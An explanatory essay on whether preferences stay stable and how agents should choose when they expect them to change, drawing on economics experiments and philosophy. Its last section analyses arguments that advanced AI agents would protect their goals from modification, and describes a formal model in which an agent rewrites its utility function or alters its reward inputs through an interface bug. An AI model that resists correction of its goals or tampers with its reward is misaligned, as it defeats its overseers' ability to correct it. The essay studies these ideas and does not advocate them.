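Many villagers seem to have misunderstood the gambles. In 2007, 19% preferred 50,000 guaranis for certain to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, and in 2009 27% did, even though the gamble could not leave them worse off and the interviewers had explained it twice. If as many others picked the better option by luck, 38% did not understand the question in 2007 and 54% did not in 2009. But leaving out the people who chose the certain amount did not raise the correlation. With only 49 people, the study could also have missed a true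 correlation of about 0.2 by chance, which is close to what Bagaïni and colleagues' estimates imply for a lottery task.

The villagers' answers to survey questions about trust were more stable than their choices in the games, perhaps because the questions were easier to understand. But trust is partly a belief. Someone who says she trusts most of her neighbours may mean that they are honest, and her answer can stay the same because they stay honest. Chuang and Schechter also suggest that people may repeat an answer because it fits their self-image or a social norm.

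### What changes when circumstances change

A person with stable preferences may choose differently because she has become richer. In one of the gambles from Paraguay, villagers could choose between a certain 50,000 guaranis and an even chance of 20,000 or 100,000. Suppose that a farmer's utility from spending c thousand guaranis is −1/c. If she has 50,000 from other sources, the certain payment gives her a utility of −1/100, or −0.0100, and the gamble gives her an average of −0.0105, so she takes the certain payment. If she has 200,000 from other sources and the same utility function, the certain payment gives her −0.00400 and the gamble an average of −0.00394, so she gambles.

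In Paraguay, thefts, illness and changes in income had no consistent effect on people's choices. Studies of disasters and wars do find effects, but their results conflict. Chuang and Schechter list five papers in which earthquakes, floods and similar disasters made people more averse to risk and six in which they made people less averse. Researchers can rarely question people before a disaster, and those who escape it often differ from the victims in other ways.

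Experience can also teach people what to expect. One villager gave all his money to an anonymous partner in a 2002 trust game and got nothing back. Five years later he told one of the researchers that he had learned his lesson. He may have come to expect less from his partners without becoming less generous.

Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to study how the market returns people have lived through affect their investing. People who had lived through poor stock returns said they were less willing to take financial risks, were less likely to own shares, and put less of their money into shares if they did own them. Recent returns had a stronger effect than distant ones, especially on the young. Those who had lived through poor stock returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, so at least part of the change was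 in their beliefs. Poor returns on bonds made people less likely to own bonds. A belief that an asset will do badly again would explain why people avoid that particular asset, whereas a general dislike of risk would not. The comparisons controlled for age and household characteristics, but they do not rule out a change in tastes as well.

Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation*, tested Stigler and Becker's approach with an experiment that changed the opportunities of women in Indian slums by randomly allotting places in a vocational training programme. The women's attitudes to risk and competition were consistent with this approach, and Chuang and Schechter report that the training had no effect on risk preferences. Confidence did seem to depend on past experience, but it is largely a belief about one's own ability, so a change in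 it is not clearly a change of taste. Finding no effect from one training programme is weak evidence that larger changes in a person's life would have none.

The best evidence that experience shapes tastes comes from grocery purchases. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) compared Americans who had moved between states with people who had always lived in the same place. About 60% of the gap between buying habits in the old state and the new one closed as soon as people moved. The rest closed so slowly that half of it remained after 20 years.

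Suppose a brand of coffee has 60% of the market where a woman grew up and 30% where she now lives. On these figures, it would make up about 42% of purchases among new arrivals like her, and still about 36% two decades later. The immediate fall from 60% to 42% reflects a change in constraints, such as prices and what the shops stock. Migrants face the same prices and shelves as their neighbours, so constraints cannot explain why they still buy the brand more often. They may have come to like the brands they grew up with, or may believe from long experience that those brands are better. Becker would say they have built up consumption capital in a brand.

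### Preferences made up on the spot

All these studies assume that people have a preference before anyone asks about it. Many psychologists doubt this and think people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind.

Preference reversals are among the main evidence that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) described them in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Suppose one bet has a 90% chance of winning £4 and another has a 30% chance of winning £14. Many people choose the safer bet when they have to take one of the two, but ask a higher price for the riskier bet when they have to sell them. A woman might choose the safer bet, for example, but ask £3.50 for it and £4.50 for the riskier one. She may do both within a few minutes, so a gradual change in her tastes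 is unlikely to explain the reversal. One suggestion is that people start from the size of the prize when they set a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to show that poor incentives or confusion had caused the reversals, but the reversals persisted when they paid people real money.

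Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Although the digits have no bearing on a product's value, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

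Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. An arbitrary number had changed how much they offered but left much of the ranking intact. Such buyers could still respond sensibly to differences in quality and price, and so pass revealed-preference tests.

Later attempts to repeat the result have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak anchoring effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Preference reversals are more secure evidence that how people are asked can change how they rank options.

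### Learning what one likes

Charles Plott, who had failed to make the reversals disappear, later proposed that people have stable preferences but must discover them through practice. On this view, answers to an unfamiliar question are first guesses, and they should become stable once people have made the choice many times and experienced the results.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig modelled this idea in *Preference Discovery* (2017). An imaginary shopper, Alice, has a fixed utility function but does not know all the numbers in it. She buys what she expects to enjoy most, and corrects her estimate of how much she likes a good only after consuming it enough times.

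Suppose a serving of carrots is really worth 5 to Alice and a serving of celeriac, a root vegetable, is worth 8. At first she believes that carrots are worth 7 and celeriac 6. She buys carrots, finds that they are worth only 5, tries celeriac and discovers that she prefers it. An observer who sees her switch may think her tastes have changed. If she had at first believed that celeriac was worth −1, she would never have tried it. She would have consistently bought carrots and missed out on 3 units of utility every time.

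In the model, the shops' stock varies, so Alice eventually buys everything she does not expect to dislike and learns her true taste for it. If she wrongly expects to dislike something, she never finds out. Stable choices therefore don't prove that people have found what is best for them. An experienced person who is pushed into trying something new should be pleasantly surprised more often than unpleasantly. Delaney and colleagues also predict less stable choices among the young, the poor and the forgetful, and for things people buy only a few times in their lives, such as houses. Tastes for risk should be especially hard to learn.

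Some experiments suggest that feedback matters. Delaney and colleagues cite van de Kuilen and Wakker, who studied the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that violates expected utility theory. Repeating the choices did not reduce the violations unless participants also saw how their gambles turned out. In other experiments, practice has narrowed the gap between what people will pay for a thing and what they demand to give it up.

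These results fit Plott's hypothesis, but they do not show that the final preference was there all along. Practice also teaches people how an experiment works, and repeated consumption may create a taste, as it does for Becker's music lover. Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by giving people different arbitrary starting points and checking whether practice brings them to the same valuation. When Ariely and colleagues paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise repeatedly, those who had first considered a higher price kept asking for more money. The participants knew what the noise was like, so lack of experience does not easily explain the difference.

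### Forecasting groups and individuals

The assumption of stable preferences works best for groups over a few years, because random errors largely cancel out in an average. If individual answers on a ten-point scale have a typical error of 2 points, the average of 1,000 answers has a typical error of 2/√1000, or about 0.06. In *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016) asked the same people six sets of questions in three waves between 2013 and 2015 and found that the averages were remarkably stable.

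Events that affect everyone can still move an average. Chuang and Schechter mention a study by Guiso and colleagues in which a sample of Italian investors became more averse to risk after the financial crisis. Meier and Sprenger cite Krupka and Stephens, who found that Americans demanded more compensation for waiting as inflation rose in the 1970s. Their tastes may not have changed, since inflation makes later dollars worth less, but a forecaster who expected the same answers would have been wrong.

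Forecasts about one person are much less accurate. Schildberg-Hörisch concludes that individual risk preferences are moderately stable, but not stable enough to justify models that assume they never change. She suggests treating each person's risk preference as a distribution around a fairly steady average, with changes over the life cycle, after major shocks, and temporarily under stress or strong emotion. If the correlation in patience from one year to the next is 0.46, as in Boston, people who are one standard deviation more patient than average this year will, on average, be only 0.46 standard deviations more patient than average next year.

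Researchers can improve such forecasts by averaging several tasks. If each lottery task has a reliability of 0.25 and the errors in different tasks are unrelated, the average of nine has a reliability of 9 × 0.25 / (1 + 8 × 0.25), or 0.75. The average would be a good measure of how someone chooses between lotteries, but it may not help much in predicting her decisions about her health or career. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring time and risk preferences*, found that people's choices in their tasks were highly stable and correlated well with their reported financial decisions, but hardly at all with decisions in other areas.

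How long preferences can be assumed stable depends on what people are choosing and on who is in the group. A grocer forecasting next month's coffee sales can ignore where her customers grew up, because the mix of customers will hardly change in a month. If many people move into the area from another state, she will forecast better by finding out what they used to drink.

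## How should an agent choose when it expects its preferences to change?

Someone who expects her preferences to change has to allow for the chance that she might not carry out her plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a person who makes the best spending plan she can will generally not keep to it, even if she learns nothing unexpected afterwards. This problem is called dynamic inconsistency, and smokers have it when they keep putting off the day they quit.

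### How delay can reverse a preference

Suppose a woman can have either 6 units of something on day 10 or 10 units on day 12. She values a prize at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. On day 0 the later prize is worth 10/13, or 0.77, and the earlier one 6/11, or 0.55, so she plans to wait. On day 10 the earlier prize is worth 6 and the later one 10/3, or 3.33, so she wants the earlier one. Her preference reverses on day 8, when each prize is worth 2.

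Her preference reverses even though she uses the same formula throughout, because the two extra days of waiting raise the number she divides by from 11 to 13 on day 0, but from 1 to 3 on day 10. If she instead took 10% off a prize's value for each day of delay, the later prize would be worth 2.82 and the earlier one 2.09 on day 0, and 8.1 and 6 on day 10. The later prize would be worth 1.35 times as much on both days, so she would never change her mind. Strotz proved that when the discount depends only on the delay, people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate.

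Giving extra weight to a particular date does not make plans unstable. Strotz's example is champagne on his birthday, 26 September. If he values it more because of the date, that extra value is the same in March as in September. His plans become unstable only if the weight he gives the champagne depends on how far away his birthday is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that humans and other animals often discount in a way that produces such reversals. Reversals also have causes other than delay. Shefrin (2025) notes that people plan which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold.

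Whether the woman's tastes have changed depends on the definition. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) defines a change in tastes as occurring when a person ranks the options still open to her differently from how her earlier utility function ranked them. By that definition her tastes change on day 8, although an economist who knew her formula could have predicted the change on day 0.

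### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser makes the plan that looks best now and doesn't foresee that she will want to revise it. She plans on day 0 to wait for the 10 units, but on day 10 she takes the 6. Strotz calls people who repeatedly do this spendthrifts.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Foresight doesn't help her in this example, because she can only predict that she will take the 6 units. It helps when she can act before her preferences reverse. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond gave the example of a man who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but would rather never try it than become an addict. He knows that once he has tried it he will prefer to continue. If he is naive, he tries it and becomes an addict, whereas if he is sophisticated he never tries it.

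A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even if her preferences have changed, an idea the philosopher Edward McClennen popularized in 1990. She waits until day 12 and gets the 10 units. If Hammond's man were resolute, he would try the drug and then stop.

An agent that isn't resolute can still get the later prize by precommitting. Suppose a friend offers on day 0 to lock away the earlier prize in exchange for 1 unit of the later one. The remaining 9 units on day 12 are worth 9/13, or 0.69, on day 0, which is still more than the earlier prize's 0.55.

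| Chooser | Without the lock | With the lock on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 6 units on day 10 | Declines it, then takes 6 units on day 10 |
| Sophisticated | 6 units on day 10 | Buys it and gets 9 units on day 12 |
| Resolute | 10 units on day 12 | Declines it and gets 10 units on day 12 |

The naive chooser sees no need for the lock, since she expects to wait anyway. The sophisticated chooser would give up as much as 2.9 units for it on day 0, but she has to act before day 7. From then on she no longer prefers 9 units on day 12 to 6 on day 10, so she would give up nothing for the lock.

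Strotz thought that people often pay to bind themselves to a plan. He spread his own salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Others joined Christmas savings clubs that paid very little. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* mentions Marshall's earlier observation that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts, although a larger stock would have cost less. Anyone who binds herself should expect to regret it for a while, because she would not need to do so if she were never going to want to break the plan. Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their options open.

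Foresight can also make a chooser worse off. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 that sophisticated choosers may take a reward too early. Suppose the woman can have 6 units today, 11 tomorrow or 21 the day after. Today these are worth 6, 5.5 and 7 to her. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the 21, but tomorrow she takes the 11, because the 21 is then worth only 21/2, or 10.5, to her. If she is sophisticated, she knows today that she would take the 11 tomorrow. Since that is worth only 5.5 to her today, she takes the 6.

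### Why stick to the plan?

The resolute chooser gets the best result by the standards of day 0. She also does better than the sophisticated chooser who buys the lock, because she receives 10 units on day 12 instead of 9. The woman always prefers 10 units on day 12 to 9 units on day 12, even on day 10. McClennen argued from such advantages that an agent who can coordinate her choices over time should not have to pay to control herself.

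On day 10, however, she could have 6 units immediately, and she prefers that to waiting for 10 units. Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice is compelling to someone assessing it but not to someone deciding how to act. The woman on day 10 can see that people who keep to their plans do well, but also that taking the 6 units now would suit her better.

One reply is that having made a plan is itself a reason to follow it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions are useful because they often make it rational not to reconsider, which saves effort and helps people resist temptation. If an agent who planned to wait for a later prize does not reconsider on day 10, she does not have to overrule her new preference. This works only if not reconsidering is a sensible general habit, since she would be foolish to keep to the plan after learning that the later prize had been cancelled.

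If the plan makes her prefer to wait, her formula did not fully describe what she wanted. If she waits but still prefers the 6 units, she is choosing against her preference. An economist who defines preference by choice cannot describe the second case, because by that definition her waiting shows that she preferred to wait.

Strotz thought that most people learn consistency from their parents and social pressure. Some come to discount at a constant rate, so their tastes have changed. Others only learn to behave as if they did, and they have occasional lapses, which Strotz identified with splurges and binges.

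### Paying to swap and swap back

Changing preferences can also cost a person money. Suppose a woman owns painting B but prefers painting A, and pays a dealer £1 to swap. Her preference then reverses and she pays £1 to swap back. She has painting B again and is £2 poorer.

This resembles the money pump that exploited the stamp collector, except that the collector's three preferences form a circle at a single time, while the woman's ranking is consistent at every moment. One reversal can cost her only one round trip, so the dealer can take more only if she keeps changing her mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about money pumps, the argument also requires her to be willing to pay something for each exchange she prefers, however much she has already paid.

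If she did not expect the reversal, the loss does not show that she was irrational. She could have made the same trades because she learnt after the first swap that A was a forgery.

Suppose instead that she knows her preference will reverse and cares only about which painting she owns in the end. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps B and all her money. If she accepts it, she ends up with B and £2 less, which is worse by her standards both before and after the reversal. Accepting would be a failure to look ahead, which a sophisticated chooser would avoid.

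She may also have wanted A on her wall for as long as she liked it best. In that case the dealer profited by providing a service, since she paid £2 for some months with the painting she preferred. A man might similarly pay to exchange his fan for a heater in autumn and pay again to get the fan back in spring.

So the swap alone does not show that there is anything wrong with changing one's preferences. Looking ahead also does not prevent every loss. The woman who buys the lock foresees everything correctly and still ends up with 9 units on day 12, although she could have had 10 by declining the lock and waiting. A follower of McClennen will count this against sophisticated choice. Its defenders can answer that waiting was never a real possibility, since without the lock she would have taken the 6 units.

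Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest divides the income from an estate, and everyone knows he will die within the year and the next oldest will take over. Each brother cares about all the others, but not equally. The oldest might set up a trust that his successors cannot change, or give his favourites extra while he can. Brothers who agreed with one another could save the cost of a trust, but paying for one would not make any of them irrational. If the comparison is sound, the woman pays for the lock because her preferences at different times conflict, and she is rational to pay if she has no cheaper way to settle the conflict.

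Some people whose tastes change cannot lose money in this way. Suppose a woman has £12 to spend over three years and her utility is logarithmic, so she divides her money in proportion to the weights she gives the years. In the first year she gives the three years weights of 1, ½ and ½, so she plans to spend £6, £3 and £3. In the second year she gives the remaining two years weights of 1 and ½, so she divides the remaining £6 into £4 and £2. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this division but still spends £6 in the first year, because with logarithmic utility, how she will divide the rest does not affect how much she wants to leave.

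Both kinds of chooser therefore spend £6, £4 and £2, as does someone whose weights are always 1, ⅔ and ⅓. Selden and Wei call such behaviour effectively consistent and show that nobody can use market trades to impoverish a consumer who behaves this way. Her purchases are the same as if her tastes had never changed, so an observer could detect the change only by knowing her plans.

An agent with stable preferences can also end up worse off by its own standards. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that gives him a weak electric current. Each week he can raise the current by a step too small to feel and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it again. He always prefers to take one more step, yet after 1,000 steps he would give up all $10 million to be free of the pain. His preferences never change, but they are cyclic, because he prefers each setting to the one before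 it and the first setting to the last.

### The Russian nobleman

A few days before the earlier prize arrives, the woman in the prize example stops preferring to wait. Other preference changes last for the rest of a person's life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

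The young man is a sophisticated chooser who has found a way to constrain his older self. It is harder to say whether he was right to use it than in the prize example, because the older man may hold his new views calmly for thirty years, whereas the temptation in that example soon passes. Parfit suggests that the man's wife may feel bound by a promise to the young man that the older man cannot release her from.

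One answer, held by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, is that people should always maximise expected utility by their current beliefs and utilities, even if that prevents their later selves from getting what they want. On this view, the nobleman should sign the document, then try to revoke it in middle age.

An agent that expects its preferences to change does not always have a reason to act on the later preference. The encyclopedia entry "Dynamic Choice" describes Massimo, who enjoys massages and cares more about future pleasures than past ones. Suppose he can have an hour-long massage on Monday or a forty-minute one on Friday. If he chooses Monday's, on Wednesday he will wish he had chosen Friday's, because it would still be ahead of him. He could avoid this regret by always choosing the later, shorter massage, but he would then get much less massage time over his life.

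Many people care now about what they will want later. Someone who loves her job may still start saving because she expects to want to retire. If present preferences already include this concern, counting her future preferences separately would count them twice. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people can be hostile to their later selves. Their example is Luke, who resents the idea that he will one day prefer fishing to working and might save less so that he cannot afford to stop. If only present preferences counted, Luke would be right to do this, but they doubt that he is.

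Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing such choices should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. A drug addict may want the drug and also want to stop wanting it, and it seems reasonable to side with the second desire. The question is less helpful to the nobleman, because he wants to keep his ideals at twenty-five but may be glad to have lost them at fifty, and he still has to decide which of these preferences should count.

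### Choosing without knowing what one will want

The nobleman at least has a good idea of what he may come to want. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices where people lack such an idea. She calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learnt otherwise, and changes their core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. Others are going to war and, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire.

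To calculate the expected utility of having a child, a woman needs to know how good each outcome would be for her. Paul thinks this depends largely on what living through it would be like. People usually judge that by imagining themselves in the situation, but the woman cannot do this before she has a child. Statistics about other parents are too coarse for her to predict how she would find it. So she cannot compare the two lives in the usual way or use decision theory to choose between them.

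Paul suggests that someone deciding whether to become a parent ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. Someone who has never tasted durian can want to find out what it tastes like without knowing whether she will enjoy it. Strohmaier and Messerli see a tension between this solution and Paul's view that people should make these choices authentically, by imagining the possible outcomes, because a choice based on the wish for discovery doesn't involve imagining them.

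Others doubt that the problem is so severe. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that a person can learn from other people's reports how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about equally often for transformative and ordinary experiences, which suggests that choosing to become a parent is no more uncertain than many other decisions.

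People may also be able to decide without knowing what the experience would be like. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed giving each consideration a weight and a score. Suppose a woman gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to the experience of parenthood. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither side, so each option gets half of its weight. Having a child then scores at least 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575, and not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, so she should have the child whatever parenthood is like. But if money counted entirely against having a child, the known scores would be 0.40 for and 0.35 against, and the experience of parenthood could decide.

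When Reuter and Messerli asked people how much the experience mattered, most gave it too little weight for it to keep them from deciding. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may have given it little weight because they could not judge the experience.

Richard Pettigrew treats the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. If 40% of parents who were once much like this woman put the utility of having a child at 2, and 60% put it at 4, her expected utility is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Isaacs objects that this averages numbers from different people's scales. One parent's 4 may represent no more value than another's 2, and ordinary utility theory provides no way to convert between their scales.

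### Weighing past, present and future selves

Someone who knows exactly how her preferences will change still has to decide which of them to follow. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group and taking a weighted average of their utilities.

Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Anne, who once dreamed of starting a family, now prefers to travel, and expects to prefer family life if she has a child.

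| Self | Weight | Settling down with a child | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Anne should travel. With these utilities, that is true whenever her present self has more than half the weight. A happier possible future can also change the answer. If there are two equally weighted future Annes, and one would value settling down at 5, the average utility of settling down rises to 1.85. But if Anne travels, she may come to love it even more, which should raise her future self's utility for travelling, because the future utility of each option has to come from the person she would be if she took it.

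Pettigrew thinks that rationality alone places few limits on the weights an agent gives her past and future selves, but he offers reasons for choosing them. A past self who saved and worked hard for Anne's present opportunities has some claim on her. Future selves should count for more if they share more of her memories, beliefs and values. He ties their weight to this overlap partly to prevent alienation. For example, a student who despises people who care about money would feel alienated if he chose business over art just because he expected to become one of them.

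Critics raise the problem of comparison here too, since the average makes sense only if Anne's selves measure utility on a common scale. She may not remember accurately how much she once wanted a family, and she cannot ask her past self. Strohmaier and Messerli also worry that Pettigrew's weights bring in broadly moral ideas, such as what she owes to her future self or whether she has "sold out", because someone who rejects those ideas should still be able to choose rationally.

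Changing the weights over time can also bring back the problem that Strotz described. Suppose the young nobleman assigns a utility of 10 to giving away the land and 2 to keeping it, while his older self would assign 3 and 9. If the young man gives his own utilities a weight of 0.7 and his older self's 0.3, giving the land away scores 7.9 and keeping it 4.1. In middle age he is closer to his new values, so he reverses the weights. Giving the land away now scores 5.1 and keeping it 6.9, so he abandons his plan and asks his wife to revoke the document, even though he averaged the utilities correctly both times.

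If he always gave the two selves equal weight, giving the land away would score 6.5 and keeping it 5.5 on both occasions, so he would not change his mind. But at twenty-five he would have to give the values of a landowner he despises as much weight as his own, which is the kind of alienation Pettigrew wanted the weights to prevent.

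## Would an artificial agent protect its goals from change?

The young Russian nobleman tried to bind his older self because he judged the future by the ideals he held at twenty-five. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this goal-content integrity, while other writers call it goal preservation. Bostrom counts it among the convergent instrumental goals, which would help an agent achieve almost anything else it might want.

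### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and its later actions can help to achieve that goal.
2. The agent can foresee how a change of final goal would alter those actions.
3. It judges the change by the goal it has now.
4. With a different final goal, it would do less for the present one.

If all four are true, the agent has a reason to prevent the change. The argument covers only final goals. An agent that wants a full coffee shelf will give up the subgoal of buying from a particular supplier when that supplier closes.

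The fourth premise can fail, because a new goal may require the same actions as the old one. Even when the premise holds, other considerations may outweigh the reason it gives the agent to protect its goal. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that exists "unless explicitly counteracted", but he avoids the word himself because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

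Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival for software. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another copy with the same goal keeps running. If someone changes the goal in every copy, all the programs survive but none works towards the old goal.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses this thesis to reject the hope that a very intelligent agent would see that a trivial goal is not worth having. For example, an agent built to compute the decimals of π would use its intelligence to compute more of them.

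### A hundred A or a hundred B

Suppose an agent runs a workshop that can make two products, A and B. Its final goal is to make as many A as possible, but it can switch to a goal of making B. It will make 100 A and no B if it keeps its goal, or 100 B and no A if it switches.

An agent that evaluates the future by its present utility function scores keeping its goal at 100 and switching at 0, so it keeps the goal. It knows that after switching it would value 100 B as highly as it now values 100 A, but that knowledge doesn't count in favour of switching, because the agent doesn't want B now.

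An agent that scores each future by the utility function it would have in that future gives 100 to both options and is indifferent between them. This assumes that one B under the new goal counts as much as one A under the old goal. Pettigrew's critics question this kind of comparison between a person's past and future selves. Such an agent could get the highest possible score without making anything by adopting a goal that every situation satisfies completely.

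Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this contrast into a formal model. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the utility function or policy that it will use at the next step. Each situation has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the utilities of future situations, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

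- A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and foresees that its future actions will follow whatever policy it installs.
- An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if it would always follow its present policy.
- A hedonistic agent scores each future situation by the utility function it will have by then.

In the workshop, they would expect the following scores, if 1,000 is the most that any goal allows and an agent with a trivially satisfied goal makes nothing:

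| Agent | Keep the goal of making A | Switch to making B | Switch to a trivially satisfied goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The ignorant agent expects to keep making 100 A whatever it does to itself, so it sees no harm in switching. If it switches, it will actually make none. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might damage its own circuitry by accident.

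"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" illustrates hedonistic self-modification with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. If the agent would earn an average of 0.6 per step by playing well, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then playing on is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Changing the utility function is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest total possible. A hedonistic agent submits the command, and at worst it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. A realistic agent does not submit it, because it foresees that it would stop trying to win.

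A realistic agent might still cheat by changing the information that goes into its utility function, while leaving the function itself alone. For example, if the function counts the rewards the agent receives, it might alter the chess program to send high rewards even when the agent loses. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule this out.

### What the theorem proves

By the main theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, every policy it later installs will also choose optimally by that function. If a new policy would choose worse after some observation that might really occur, the agent would expect less utility from it than from keeping its present policy, so the agent would not install the new policy. The same reasoning applies to every later policy the agent considers.

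The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It may even install a policy that would act badly in situations that its own choices prevent. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that one of the agent's best policies does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues show that all of these policies are harmless in this sense, which is more useful to a designer who cannot control how the agent chooses among equally good policies.

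The theorem assumes perfect optimisation. If an agent makes small mistakes in judging its own rewrites, these mistakes can accumulate, and the agent can eventually fail to preserve its goal even if it tries to at every step. For example, if each rewrite preserves 99% of what the previous version would have achieved, then after 100 rewrites the agent will achieve only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what the original would have.

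### When the present goal recommends a change

Suppose a trader offers to deliver 150 A if the workshop agent switches to making B. Switching scores 150 by its present goal and refusing scores 100, so it should accept. It should also ask the trader to put the 150 A out of its reach, because after switching it would melt them down to make B.

This trade does not contradict the theorem. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes depends only on its actions in the world, not on its utility function. The trader breaks that assumption by paying for the switch itself.

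Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its own final goals. If others can see an agent's goals, it may gain by changing them. For example, a potential partner might refuse a deal because it expects the agent to break its word, so the agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments and let the partner verify the change. The agent may also want to please others who prefer that it have different goals.

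An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Bostrom compares such an agent to someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, partly because she wants to become a person who cares about someone else for their own sake.

An agent may also have reason to change its goals to save storage. Suppose part of its utility function covers an emergency with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, and having the right goal then would save 100 A. That part is worth 0.1 A on average, so if storing it uses 1 A, the agent should delete it. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goal, so the third premise holds and only the conclusion has exceptions.

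An agent may also have to restate its goal because its concepts have changed, a possibility Bostrom mentions in a footnote citing Peter de Blanc. For example, an agent might want as much water as possible and think of water as a single uniform substance. It then learns that water consists of molecules, a few of which contain a heavier form of hydrogen. If its tank holds 100 litres, 10 of them heavy water, it could restate its goal to count all 100 litres as water or only the other 90.

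Wanting to preserve its goal does not help the agent choose between the two translations, because its old concept did not distinguish them. The agent can only rule out translations that clearly conflict with the old goal, such as one that counts oil. An agent could therefore protect its goal as carefully as possible and still come to pursue something its designers did not intend.

### The timing objection

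The argument that an artificial agent would protect its goals is supposed to rely only on instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In their view, an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it, so it never fails to take a means it needs for a goal it has.

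In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and the next day she stops because she no longer wants a blue wall. On the view Southan and his co-authors defend, she is never instrumentally irrational.

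The critic replies that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Pressing the button is therefore a necessary means to something she wants at that time.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They agree that people should not normally give up means they will need later. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because losing the goal never makes the agent fail at a goal it still has. The critic answers that instrumental irrationality is not taking the necessary means, even if the agent no longer has the goal when it fails.

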